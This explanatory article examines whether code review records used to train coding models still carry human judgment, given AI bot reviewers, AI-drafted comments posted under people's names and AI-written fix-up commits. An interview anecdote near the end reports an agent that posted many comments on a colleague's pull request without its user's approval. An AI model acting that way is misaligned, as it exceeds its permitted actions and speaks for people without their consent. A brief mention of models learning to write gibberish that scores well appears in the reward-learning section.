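# AI-assisted reviewers and fixers in code review data: does the signal still carry human judgment?

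## How code review becomes training data

In code review, developers read a colleague's change to a program before it joins the shared code. Teams do this to catch bugs, keep code readable and spread knowledge of the code among developers. For the many open-source projects on GitHub, review also leaves a public record of the code as first proposed, the reviewers' comments and the edits that followed. Companies and academic groups train coding models (large language models that write and repair programs) on this record. They have mostly treated it as human supervision, meaning training data that shows which outputs people want. But reviewers now use AI to draft comments and developers use it to repair code, so some of what looks like human judgment in the record is model output.

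### One pull request

Take an invented case. A developer adds a function to a web service that looks up user accounts from a list of id numbers:

```python
def get_users(ids):
    return db.fetch_all("users", ids)
```

The developer saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes with a short message, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the commit into the project's main code. GitHub displays the proposal as a diff, a listing of the lines added and removed. A reviewer attaches a review comment to the second line: "Please put an upper bound on the number of ids." The reviewer has a reason that appears nowhere in the diff. A month earlier another team's script sent 40,000 ids in a single request, and the database stopped responding. The developer answers with a fix-up commit, a later commit in the same pull request that changes the code in response to review:

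```python
def get_users(ids):
    if len(ids) > 100:
        raise ValueError("at most 100 ids per request")
    return db.fetch_all("users", ids)
```

The reviewer approves and the developer merges the change. Real pull requests often go through several such rounds, and some never merge.

### Text, examples and rewards

A model builder can turn the whole pull request into a long text and train a model to predict it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this in two layouts, using merged pull requests from GitHub projects with at least five stars, a rough measure of popularity. The first layout collapses all the commits into a final diff, so in the example the model would see a function that had a limit from the start, with no sign that anyone had asked for it. The second, a "commit pack", keeps the commits in order and treats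 each commit message as reasoning and its edit as an action. The diffs supplied about 50 billion tokens and the commit packs about 20 billion. The paper describes the commits as "human-authored". For ethical reasons, Yang and colleagues strip developers' signatures and GitHub IDs from the packs, which protects privacy but can also delete the lines that would show that a tool wrote a commit.

The record can also serve as a set of worked examples. Here the unit is the review triple: the code before, the review comment, and the code after the fix. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, worked with 176,616 triples from public GitHub projects in nine programming languages. A triple supports two exercises. In comment generation the model receives the code change and has to produce the reviewer's comment. In code refinement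 it receives the code and the comment and has to produce the developer's fix. For comment generation, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log P(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁),

where c is the code change and rₜ is the token at position t of the human comment. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the exact words the reviewer used. This is a crude target. One reviewer in the dataset wrote "can you move the declaration outside of the loop?", and a model that suggests initializing the variable before the loop has made the same point, yet the loss penalizes it for the wording.

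That weakness is why researchers use the record as a source of reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a comment, a scoring function grades it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring comments more likely. Ben Sghaier and colleagues built their system, CoRAL, from CodeLlama-7B, a small open coding model they had already fine-tuned on the triples, and tested two kinds of score.

One kind of reward measures similarity to the human comment. A separate program converts both comments into vectors that represent their meaning, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. The other kind measures usefulness. A second copy of CodeLlama, trained for code refinement, tries to make the fix from the generated comment, and the reward depends on how close its code is to what the developer committed. The team measured closeness with the second model's loss and with CrystalBLEU,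 a similarity score designed for code. In the example, "reject requests with more than 100 ids" would get a high reward because the second model could write nearly the same check, while "this function looks risky" would get a low one. The team subtracted a penalty from either reward as the model drifted from its starting version, because without the penalty a model can learn to write gibberish that scores well.

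| Training of the comment model | Median BLEU against the human comment | Average score before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on triples only | 7.05 | – |
| Reward from the second model's loss | 7.31 | 0.69 → 0.68 (lower is better) |
| Reward from similarity to the human comment | 7.68 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| Reward from CrystalBLEU of the fix | 8.67 | 0.77 → 0.84 |

BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share, on a scale up to 100, so all of these comments still differ a good deal from the human ones in wording. Oddly, rewarding a good fix brought the comments closer to the reviewers' words than rewarding similar meaning did. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge which comments were more useful. Across 1,000 pairs, it chose the CrystalBLEU version's comment in 70% and the comment from the model that was only fine-tuned in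 25%. The researchers judged 100 pairs by hand and agreed with o3-mini on 76. That is decent agreement, but the model's choices may still differ from a developer's, and no working developer used the comments.

The similarity reward uses the reviewer's comment as its standard, and the usefulness reward uses the developer's fix. If the developer in the example had handed the repair to a coding agent, the usefulness reward would measure how well a comment leads one model to reproduce another model's code, even though the reviewer wrote every word of the original comment.

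Later designs rely less on a single reference comment. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a generated review for covering the items on a checklist, adds feedback from a language model, and discourages excess length. *Kimi-Dev* rewards a patch only if it passes tests, however closely it resembles the original.

### The present scale

The largest openly documented use of code review data is as text for a model to predict. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, October 2026), from a team at NVIDIA, describes a recipe for midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant or agent. The corpus holds 12.1 million merged pull requests from public GitHub projects with at least ten stars. Each example provides the project's metadata, the date, the file tree and the surrounding code, and the model must reconstruct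 the submitted changes. The team added linked issues (bug reports and feature requests), review discussions and the evolution of the patch "when available", but did not report how often that was. Issue and pull request data make up 40.8% of the training blend, or 205 billion of 500 billion tokens. The paper also cites GLM-5, another model, whose midtraining used roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests.

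After the full midtraining run, NVIDIA's smaller model solved 64.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, compared with 60.7% without midtraining. It is hard to say how much of that gain comes from pull requests. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, midtraining without any recorded sessions of AI agents raised the score only from 59.7% to 60.5%, while adding those sessions raised it to 63.5%. Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. The recipe shows that pull requests enter training in bulk, but not what the review discussions inside them contribute.

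None of the filters described in the recipe's appendix on issue and pull request data concerns AI authorship. Where a pull request links to an issue, a language model checks whether the two match and looks for seven faults, such as a wrong issue reference, a partial fix or a change that does much more than the issue asks. The team discards some faulty pairs and repairs others. Where there is no linked issue, it drops pull requests that change only README files or no more than three lines. The main text also mentions removing "generated content". Singhal and colleagues do not define the phrase, but it more likely means files produced by build tools than AI output, because elsewhere in the appendix they list "generated files" beside lockfiles, which package managers write automatically to record software versions. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen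 and colleagues (2026) cut 16.4 million raw pull requests to about 2 million. They discarded pull requests created by bot accounts, but that rule cannot catch AI text posted under a person's name.

### Why builders wanted human review

Human review was worth collecting because a reviewer could supply information that the model lacked. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Chen, Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators to explain what was wrong with short Python programs that a model had failed to get right. A second model used the explanations to repair the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on 78 repairs that passed the tests. The fine-tuned model solved 36% of new tasks at the first attempt, up from 26% before. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote both the explanations and the repairs, the fine-tuned model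 solved 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt. InstructGPT's explanations covered fewer bugs, and in some it called a broken program correct.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) makes a similar comparison without any training. GPT-4 tried to repair 40 of its own failing programs, using either its own feedback or feedback from 16 human programmers. The repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's feedback and 52.6% of the time with the humans' feedback. GPT-4's feedback was plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans.

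Those models are long obsolete, and Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow. The best recent evidence that people still add something comes from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of changes to agent instruction files, the plain-language documents that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Yang, He and Zhou collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised, checked them by hand, and ran three AI reviewers on the same pull requests with access to the full project. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human concerns. They tended to miss doubts about whether a rule was true, necessary or still current. This result should not be generalized to ordinary code, where tests and compilers give a model much more information. The measure also gives no credit for valid problems that no human mentioned, and a second human reviewer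 would surely have missed some of the first one's points too.

Much of the difference probably comes from what a reviewer knows besides the diff. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, inspected 383 pairs of diffs and comments from a widely used dataset and judged 184 of them (48%) to be poor training examples. In 61 of these, the comment depended on something outside the diff, as the request for an upper bound did. A model trained on such a pair gets the comment without the reason for it, such as the outage behind that request, and Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that the model learns to guess at reviews. A comment that is valuable because of what the reviewer knows can therefore be a bad training example when the builder supplies only the diff. Most of the other poor examples were questions or passing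 remarks that asked for no change. These can still be useful to a team, and Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, likewise found that people comment on understanding, testing and shared knowledge, while AI reviewers comment mostly on defects and code improvements.

Some researchers think the human advantage is ending. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that the reviewer's present role will shrink as agents take over inspection, and that agents can explain a change more fully than a senior engineer does in a rushed comment. The disagreement is partly about where the relevant knowledge is kept. An agent may well ask for the upper bound if the database outage is described in a document it can open, but it can't if only the reviewer remembers the outage.

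### Four ways a model gets into the record

Here, contamination in review data means model output that someone records or uses as if it were independent human judgment. Judgment is independent when a person forms it without first seeing the model's assessment. A dataset builder's ability to detect contamination depends on provenance, the record of who or what produced a comment or piece of code. The example can go wrong in four places.

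An AI review tool may post a comment such as "no upper bound on ids" under its own account. The comment contaminates a dataset only if the dataset's builder removes the account name and groups the comment with human ones. Labels written by a model are legitimate data when their source is disclosed. For example, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) uses 882 reference comments on programs by coding agents, and states that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the comments by comparing each program with a reference solution.

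The reviewer may instead ask a model for comments and post one of them, edited or not. This AI-drafted comment appears under the reviewer's name, and the rest of the pull request may not show that a model drafted it. Anyone who sorts reviewers by account type, as Zhong and colleagues did, will count the comment as human.

A reviewer may also read a model's draft, close it, and write every word of the comment unaided. The draft may still have influenced which lines the reviewer looked at and which concerns came to mind. Psychologists call this influence of a first suggestion anchoring. Inspecting the comment's wording cannot show whether it happened, because the reviewer wrote all of it.

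Finally, a human may write the comment in the middle of the review triple while a model writes some or all of the fix-up commit at the end. For example, a developer might paste the comment into a coding agent, glance at the result and commit it. These AI-assisted fixes matter most to anyone who trains a model on fixes or uses them to compute a reward.

AI involvement does not by itself make a label wrong. A comment that the function needs an upper bound is correct whether a person or a model wrote it, and the same is true of a check that works. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on model-written repairs that followed human feedback and passed the tests solved 36% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 33% for a model trained on repairs the annotators had written themselves. Human authorship does not guarantee quality either, since 184 of the 383 examples were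 poor.

Contamination removes the label's independence, and with it the chance for the model to learn something new. Suppose the reviewer had posted an AI draft that asked for a clearer function name. The request might be sensible and the developer might carry it out, and the pull request would then enter a dataset as a valid human comment with a successful fix. The dataset would contain nothing about the outage, which only the reviewer knew about.

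## Who writes review comments now

Bot comments, which an AI tool posts under its own account, are the easiest AI contribution to recognize, and on some projects they now outnumber comments from people. Instructions that people write to coding agents are harder to classify, and AI-drafted comments that people post as their own are the hardest to recognize.

### Tools with their own accounts

GitHub sells an AI reviewer called Copilot code review. According to the company's March 2026 blog post *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the tool had done 60 million reviews since its launch in April 2025 and accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. It left feedback in 71% of its reviews and averaged about 5.1 comments per review. More than 12,000 organizations had set it to review every pull request. The post does not define a review, so the one-in-five figure is rough.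 That figure also leaves out competing tools such as CodeRabbit and Gemini Code Assist, so the total share for AI must be higher.

A review that runs automatically may go unread. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) introduced separate counts of these two groups for companies that buy the tool. Active users interact with Copilot's reviews, while passive users get the reviews on their pull requests but do nothing with them.

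The best source on what AI reviewers write and what developers do about it is the comparison of human and AI reviewers by Zhong and colleagues. They collected 278,790 inline conversations (comment threads attached to particular lines of code) from 54,330 pull requests in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. They sorted the conversations by which account submitted the code and which posted the first comment.

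| First comment from | Code submitted by | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Person | 154,469 | 55.4% |
| Person | Person | 116,874 | 41.9% |
| Person | AI agent | 6,519 | 2.3% |
| AI agent | AI agent | 928 | 0.3% |

Agents opened 55.7% of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied. This figure doesn't represent GitHub as a whole, because the study included only projects where agents had reviewed at least 100 pull requests.

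In 872 of the 928 conversations where an agent commented on an agent's code (94%), the agent was reviewing its own code. A review triple from one of these pull requests would contain a product's code and the same product's review of it, possibly with no human contribution. The group is tiny, but its 0.3% share is a minimum because it covers only code that an agent submitted under its own account. If a developer has an agent write the code and then opens the pull request personally, the table credits the code to a person.

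Zhong and colleagues also measured how human and AI comments differ. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the first comment of each conversation into nine types, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 383. More than 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. About half of the human comments proposed improvements. People tried to understand the code in 31% of their comments on human-written code, for example by asking why a change removed a mock credential from a test, and in 17% of their comments on agent-written code. In 4–6% of their comments, people shared knowledge, for example by pointing to an existing file that showed how the project sets up a release.

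Agent and human comments also differed in form. On human-written code, 88% of agent comments named a weakness and proposed a correction without asking anything, compared with 31% of human comments. This makes bot comments look like very good training data, whereas Centellas-Claros and colleagues counted many human questions among their poor training examples. A dataset builder who selects for clear, actionable comments and ignores account names will therefore tend to select bot comments.

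### What developers do with bot suggestions

Some comments contain replacement code that the developer can commit directly. In the same 300 projects, agents made 88,011 of these suggestions and people made 25,673. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, nobody reverted the change, and the pull request was merged. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. The gap was about as wide for defects (16.7% against 53.7%) as for code improvements (16.8% against 59.2%), so agents choosing harder topics does not explain it. Developers adopted human suggestions most often (75.8%) when the suggestions passed on project knowledge, such as the fact that a class had recently been renamed. Agents made too few suggestions of that kind for a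 comparison.

Agent suggestions have a low adoption rate partly because some of them are bad. In a sample of 383 unadopted agent suggestions that had drawn a reply, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled. But in 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem another way, so the agent had probably found a real problem. Human reviewers can also withhold approval, which gives developers a reason to comply regardless of a suggestion's merit. Adoption rates therefore reflect both the quality of the suggestion and the authority of the reviewer, and the study cannot separate the two.

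Applying the two rates to the totals gives roughly 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. A dataset restricted to adopted suggestions, with adoption taken as a sign of human approval, would therefore still be about half model output. In source code, the adopted agent suggestions also added slightly more code than the human ones (0.24 lines on average against 0.09) and slightly raised its measured complexity, while human suggestions lowered it. These effects are small per suggestion, but a model trained on many thousands of such suggestions could learn to write longer and more complex code.

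Between 85% and 87% of the review conversations that AI agents opened got no reply after the agent's first comments. When people reviewed human-written code, almost half of the conversations went beyond one comment. Data collected from agent comments will therefore contain less of the reasoning behind decisions, even when a developer considered a comment and chose to ignore it.

### How fast projects changed

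*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, follows projects over a longer period. It analyzes 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divides each project's history into three eras, separated by the first review from a language model and the first review from an agent. An agent here is a tool that can also look up other parts of the project and run programs before it comments. The projects showed three patterns in how quickly AI reviewers spread.

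| Pattern of adoption | Share of projects | Pull requests with a language-model reviewer in the second era | Pull requests with an agent reviewer in the third era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8% | 36% |
| Rapid from the second era | 22% | 91% | 93% |
| Rapid from the third era | 32% | 19% | 76% |

The last column averages about 61%, weighted by the number of projects. All of these projects adopted AI reviewers, because the researchers started from 2,490 active projects and kept only those with more than 400 reviewed pull requests in every era, a condition that a project without AI reviewers could never meet. The table is best read as a description of what happens after a busy project starts using agents. The share of reviews involving an agent varies widely, but even in the gradual group it was over a third.

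The study also found that when an agent opened the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of pull requests. They posted a summary of the change, and a person answered with a single short comment. In one case an agent summarized a bug fix and the human replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the fix. A person wrote that comment from a personal account, so any account-based filter would keep it as human. But the reviewer wrote it after the agent's summary and was open about having checked little, so there is no reason to treat it as independent judgment.

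Reviews of this sort finished faster than human-only reviews in the gradual group and in the group that adopted agents rapidly, but not in the group that had relied on language models early. Review practice did not improve by the researchers' measures, which counted warning signs such as very large changes, missing descriptions and "review buddies", meaning one reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Review buddies appeared in 16% of human-only reviews, 53% of reviews with agents and 60% of reviews with language models. Much of that increase is almost automatic, since a bot that reviews every pull request meets the definition for every author. The concentration still matters for a training set, because hundreds of projects with different human reviewers may all contribute comments from the same few products.

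### People who write to agents

When an agent submits the code, the human reviewer often addresses the agent directly. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, using projects with at least 100 stars from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests labeled by whether an agent or a person created them. For a fair comparison, they also separately analyzed the projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

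| Pull requests | Number | With a recorded review | Of those reviewed: AI only | Humans only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all projects | 33,596 | 38.6% | 58.8% | 10.1% | 31.1% |
| Agent-written, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 71.1% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 34.3% |
| Human-written, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 65.5% | 52.9% | 25.2% | 21.9% |

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each. Human-only review was three times as common on human-written code as on agent-written code, but it still accounted for only a quarter of the human-written pull requests that were reviewed. More than half of those had only AI reviewers. The true amount of human attention was surely higher, because a maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or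 difficulty of the changes, so authorship may not be the only cause of the difference.

Agents wrote 71.6% of the 39,122 review comments on agent-written pull requests. People wrote the other 11,118, of which 28.4% were instructions to an agent and another 7.1% were commands to other automation, such as a request to rerun the tests. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, instructions to agents made up 25.9% of human comments on the agent-written ones and 1.6% on the human-written ones.

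Duma and colleagues used text patterns to classify a comment as an instruction if it paired an agent's name with a command such as "fix", "rebase" or "update". The category was correct for 96.5% of 800 comments that the researchers checked by hand. Comments that matched no pattern went into a default category called human review, which held 64.5% of the human comments on agent-written code and included "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). The share of human comments that evaluated the code was therefore below 64.5%, unless many of the instructions also evaluated it.

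Some instructions to agents probably carry human judgment. Suppose an agent had submitted the user-lookup function that needed an upper bound, and the reviewer who remembered the database outage had written "@copilot update this to reject more than 100 ids". The pattern would classify this comment as an instruction to an agent, but it contains the same judgment as a request to a colleague. "@copilot rebase this" contains no judgment about the code. Someone building a dataset who discards every instruction would lose both comments, but would keep comments like "thanks", which contain no judgment about the code either. Duma and colleagues did not measure how many instructions had substance.

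The comparison by Zhong and colleagues suggests that people adapt their review comments when the code comes from an agent. On agent-written code, 32.6% of human reviewers' comments made a suggestion without asking a question or explaining what was wrong, compared with 11.7% on human-written code. Reviewers have less need to justify a request to an agent that will carry it out regardless. But these comments are worse training examples because they omit the reason for the change.

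These conversations also contain material that has little to do with code. In one, from the agoric-sdk project, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then explained that it could not create pull requests. The conversation ran for sixteen turns and ended with the reviewer complaining about offers the agent could not fulfill. A human wrote all of the reviewer's remarks, but a model trained on them would learn mostly about the failings of an earlier agent.

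Account labels were sometimes wrong even for these visible participants. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev after manual inspection showed that bots or AI agents had created them. They also removed more than 1,000 comments by automated accounts that GitHub listed as ordinary users.

### Drafts that reviewers post

Researchers normally can't count AI-drafted comments posted under a person's name. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) could do so in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* because they ran the drafting tool, RevMate. They gave it to 28 reviewers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox and publishes its code, and 31 at Ubisoft, a games company whose code is private. The trial lasted five weeks at Mozilla and six at Ubisoft and covered 587 reviews of proposed changes. RevMate ran on GPT-4o, so its acceptance rates are out of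 date as a measure of what models can do, but the trial's findings on how drafts enter the record still apply.

When a reviewer opened a proposed change, RevMate had GPT-4o summarize it. For half of the reviewers, RevMate then retrieved related functions from the project. For the other half, it retrieved similar past changes with the comments people had made on them. GPT-4o used this material to write review comments, then filtered out those that seemed invalid or merely descriptive in a separate conversation. The remaining comments appeared beside the code. A reviewer could edit each one and add it to the review, or ignore it and choose a reason.

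The two companies had different policies on generative AI, and this produced a useful natural contrast.

| | Mozilla | Ubisoft |
|---|---|---|
| Name on an accepted draft | RevMate | The reviewer |
| Drafts evaluated | 418 | 1,185 |
| Drafts accepted | 34 (8.1%) | 85 (7.2%) |
| Accepted drafts that the reviewer edited | 7 (21%) | 30 (35%) |

Mozilla's review system contains 34 comments from an account called RevMate. The usual filter would remove them as bot comments. This would be cautious, but it would discard some human work, since a Mozilla developer picked each comment and reworded seven. Keeping all 34 as pure model output would mislabel those seven.

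Someone collecting review data at Ubisoft would find 85 comments from professional developers with an average of 10.9 years of experience. GPT-4o drafted these comments, but the account names would not distinguish them from comments the same developers wrote alone. The developers left 55 drafts unchanged and edited the other 30. Most of those edits would not help much in telling the comments apart, because 19 of them only shortened the draft. Anyone using this history to train a model on the habits of senior reviewers would unknowingly be training it on GPT-4o's phrasing.

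Neither review system would contain the drafts that people turned down, because when a reviewer ignored a draft, its box disappeared and left no record there. Olewicki and colleagues logged the original draft, any edited version, the verdict, the reason and the time in the tool's own database, but a collector who had only the review history could not reconstruct that information.

### Why low acceptance points to human selection

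The low acceptance rates were partly a failure for the tool's makers, but they are somewhat reassuring for a data collector. GPT-4o had already filtered its own comments, and reviewers still rejected or passed over more than nine in ten of those that remained. An accepted draft therefore reflects a human decision that the model's filter had not made, even when the reviewer changed none of its words. If reviewers had accepted 95% of the drafts, a collector could not have told whether the drafts were excellent or the reviewers were accepting them without much thought.

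Ubisoft's acceptance rate was low partly because reviewers opened 410 drafts without giving a verdict, and Olewicki and colleagues counted these as not accepted. Without them, the rate would be 11%. But Mozilla's version held back accepted comments until the reviewer had judged every draft, and its rate was still only 8.1%. Mozilla's reviewers dismissed 151 drafts as trivial and 142 as incorrect, so they seem to have read the drafts and found most of them inadequate.

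Reviewers also accepted drafts on some topics much more often than others. At Ubisoft, they accepted 18.6% of drafts about refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, and 5.2% of drafts about how the code functioned. Mozilla's rates were almost the same, at 18.2% and 4.8%. At Ubisoft this works out to about 32 refactoring comments among the 85 accepted, or 38%. By comparison, Ubisoft's *Impact of an LLM-based Code Review Assistant in practice* (2025) reports that refactoring made up 14.5% of the drafts and 15.8% of a sample of 1,211 human-written comments. The model's drafts had roughly the same mix of topics as human comments, and the reviewers' choices then shifted that mix toward refactoring. A language model assigned these categories and agreed only moderately with human labelers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference in acceptance is large.

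A reviewer can only select from what the model offers, which would not have included the database outage. Selection therefore shows that a person thought the comment worth making, but not what that person would have said without the tool. Reviewers ignored another 8–9% of the drafts but marked them as useful tips for themselves, so some drafts may also have influenced comments that appear entirely human.

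At Ubisoft, reviewers accepted 8.9% of the draft comments that GPT-4o had modeled on past human comments and 5.3% of those it had based on related code. Olewicki and colleagues suspect that the first kind resembled what reviewers were used to seeing and publishing. However, when tips are counted along with accepted comments, reviewers rated more of the code-based drafts useful in some way (32.2% against 24.5%). Reviewers therefore don't always publish the comments they find most informative, and a later model trained on the published comments would learn their preference for familiar style.

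### What happened after a draft was posted

Once posted, accepted drafts led to code changes about as often as human comments did. This comparison covers only Ubisoft, where Olewicki and colleagues followed 69 accepted drafts in completed reviews and 1,211 human comments from reviews outside the trial. Developers later revised the surrounding block of code after 74% of accepted drafts and 73% of human comments. They revised the exact line after 62% and 64%, respectively.

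With only 69 drafts, the 74% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the near tie is partly luck. The measure is also loose, since a developer may revise a line for reasons unrelated to the comment on it. Dataset builders commonly have similarly loose measures, and many rely on a resolution label, which records whether later code addressed a comment. If the label is based on whether nearby code changed, it won't distinguish accepted drafts from human comments. The one clear difference was that 23% of accepted drafts drew a reply, compared with 34% of human comments. That difference may help describe a large collection, but it can't be used to determine the origin of any one comment.

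After the trial, Ubisoft integrated RevMate into production for both peer review and self-review, in which developers run the tool on their own code. If they correct a problem before asking a colleague for review, the review has no comment about it and no fix-up commit. Olewicki and colleagues had found demand for self-review, as Ubisoft's reviewers marked 12.8% of the drafts as more useful to the developer than to the reviewer. Wider self-review would reduce the number of AI-drafted comments in the record, but it would also remove many of the easy problems that human reviewers used to catch.

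### How common private drafting is

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what share of the review comments under human names began as model drafts. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It draws on a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, conducted in July and August 2026, and interviews with 24 others. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review themselves, and 80% of these users did so at least half the time.

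In the survey, 996 respondents reported how they currently used AI in review, and they could choose several answers. Of these, 46% generated comments and posted a selection, 39% edited generated comments before posting them, 13% posted them by hand without changes, and 23% had them posted automatically. Many also used AI in ways that put no generated text into the review, with 79% using it to understand the change and guide their reading and 67% discussing comments with it.

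The survey shows that drafting review comments with AI is ordinary practice at one company with generous access to AI tools, but not what share of comments are drafted this way. If half of all reviewers post AI drafts and everyone writes the same number of comments, the share would be 5% if drafts make up a tenth of what those reviewers post, and 45% if they make up nine tenths. The survey results are compatible with either figure. Only 9% of those surveyed responded, and developers with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The questions about posting did not ask whose name appeared on the comments.

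Newman and colleagues found that 93% of respondents had seen a review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 69% had seen AI-generated comments from some other source. Respondents could report only comments they believed were AI-generated, based on a disclosure or the style. Some will have missed well-edited AI drafts, and others may have mistaken a colleague's stiff prose for a model's.

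The interviews suggest that reviewers have no settled convention for attributing comments to themselves or to AI. One said that AI made criticism easier to deliver, because the reviewer could tell the author that it came from the AI. Others added a note to assure authors that they had personally reviewed the code. One developer ran an agent that presented its findings one at a time for the developer to approve, reject, skip or discuss, much as RevMate did. The same developer described the embarrassment of an agent that had "gone rogue" and, on the developer's behalf, covered a colleague's pull request with comments that the developer had neither written nor chosen.

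## Who writes the fixes that follow a comment

A model can also write the fix-up commit, even when a person wrote the comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes MetaMateCR, a system at Meta that processes thousands of reviewers' comments a week and offers the developer a patch, a ready-made edit to the code.

### From comment to commit at Meta

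Suppose the developer of the user-lookup function worked at Meta and had just received the request for an upper bound on the number of ids. GPT-4o first decides whether the comment is actionable, meaning that a code change could address it. On 240 comments that people had labeled, it found 92% of the actionable ones, and 81% of the comments it called actionable had that label. Another model then receives the file, the comment and the lines the comment refers to, and writes a patch. Automated checks build the program with the patch, run the relevant tests and scan for common errors.

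The developer sees the patch if it passes these checks or if the reviewer has approved it. The developer can edit the patch before accepting it, and accepting it creates a new version of the developer's own proposed change. In the code history alone, the patch would look like the developer's response to the reviewer, but Meta's review tool keeps the original suggestion and marks it as merged, so someone with access to that tool could trace the patch to the model.

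Many developers copy the patch into their own editor instead of clicking "Accept". To catch these cases, Maddila and colleagues check whether the final code matches the patch exactly at the same line numbers. If the developer has renamed a variable or moved the code, the system counts the patch as discarded, so the discarded group includes some AI-assisted fixes that even Meta's own logs record as the developer's work alone.

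### What the patch models learned from

Meta tuned its patch models on its own review history. Maddila and colleagues began with 5,000 pairs of a reviewer's comment and the patch an engineer had pushed in response. Two experts checked whether each comment called for a code change and gave clear instructions, and whether the patch followed them. They kept 2,900 pairs, which contract workers then expanded to 18,000 over 14 weeks.

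Maddila and colleagues trained a small model from Meta's Llama family to imitate the human verdicts. It did the rest of the labeling in less than a day and approved another 46,000 pairs, which was 72% of the final 64,000. On 700 test pairs, people had also approved 88% of the pairs that the model approved. At that rate, about 5,500 of the 46,000 would have failed a human check. The team accepted some loss of quality to get a larger dataset. They do not describe checking whether engineers had used AI to write the original patches.

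| Model that wrote the patches | Exact match with the engineer's code in a test on 206 pairs | Developers applied, per actionable comment | Developers applied, per patch shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 10.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama tuned on 2,900 pairs | 63% | 16.1% | 27.5% |
| Llama tuned on 64,000 pairs | 68% | 19.7% | 28.7% |

These figures date from November 2024 to March 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. The last improvement may not be due entirely to the larger dataset, because the final model could also read eight times as much text at once. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives the share of actionable comments for which developers saw a patch, which rose from about 59% with the first tuned model to 69% with the second. Developers applied nearly the same share of the patches they saw from each model, so most of the gain came from more patches reaching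 developers, and only a little from developers applying them more often.

### When reviewers saw the patches

In a randomized trial in late 2024, Meta showed developers and reviewers patches that GPT-4o had written in response to review comments. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review than those in a control group without patches. Reviewers also spent more time looking at each change (5.5% in the paper's text, 6.7% in its table) because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. Meta then collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, and a second trial found no significant slowdown. Developers applied patches at about the same rate as before.

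The redesign made sense for a busy company, but it probably removed some useful evidence. The reviewer knows best what the comment meant, and is now less likely to judge the patch before the developer accepts it. Google's earlier system showed suggested edits to the reviewer first to get that judgment. Developers used its edits to address 7.5% of all reviewer comments, according to a 2024 report by Google researchers summarized in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Meta's 19.7% looks much higher partly because it excludes comments that GPT-4o judged not actionable.

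### Agents that take comments as instructions

Developers can now request AI fixes on GitHub without a special system like Meta's. GitHub's *Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) lists the option of replying to a review comment with "@copilot Address this comment". Copilot's own review comments have a "Fix with Copilot" button. According to GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), a developer can hand over several comments at once, choose the model and have the agent change the pull request directly. An earlier version of the button posted a comment on the developer's behalf asking Copilot to make the change, so even the instruction could be text that no person had typed.

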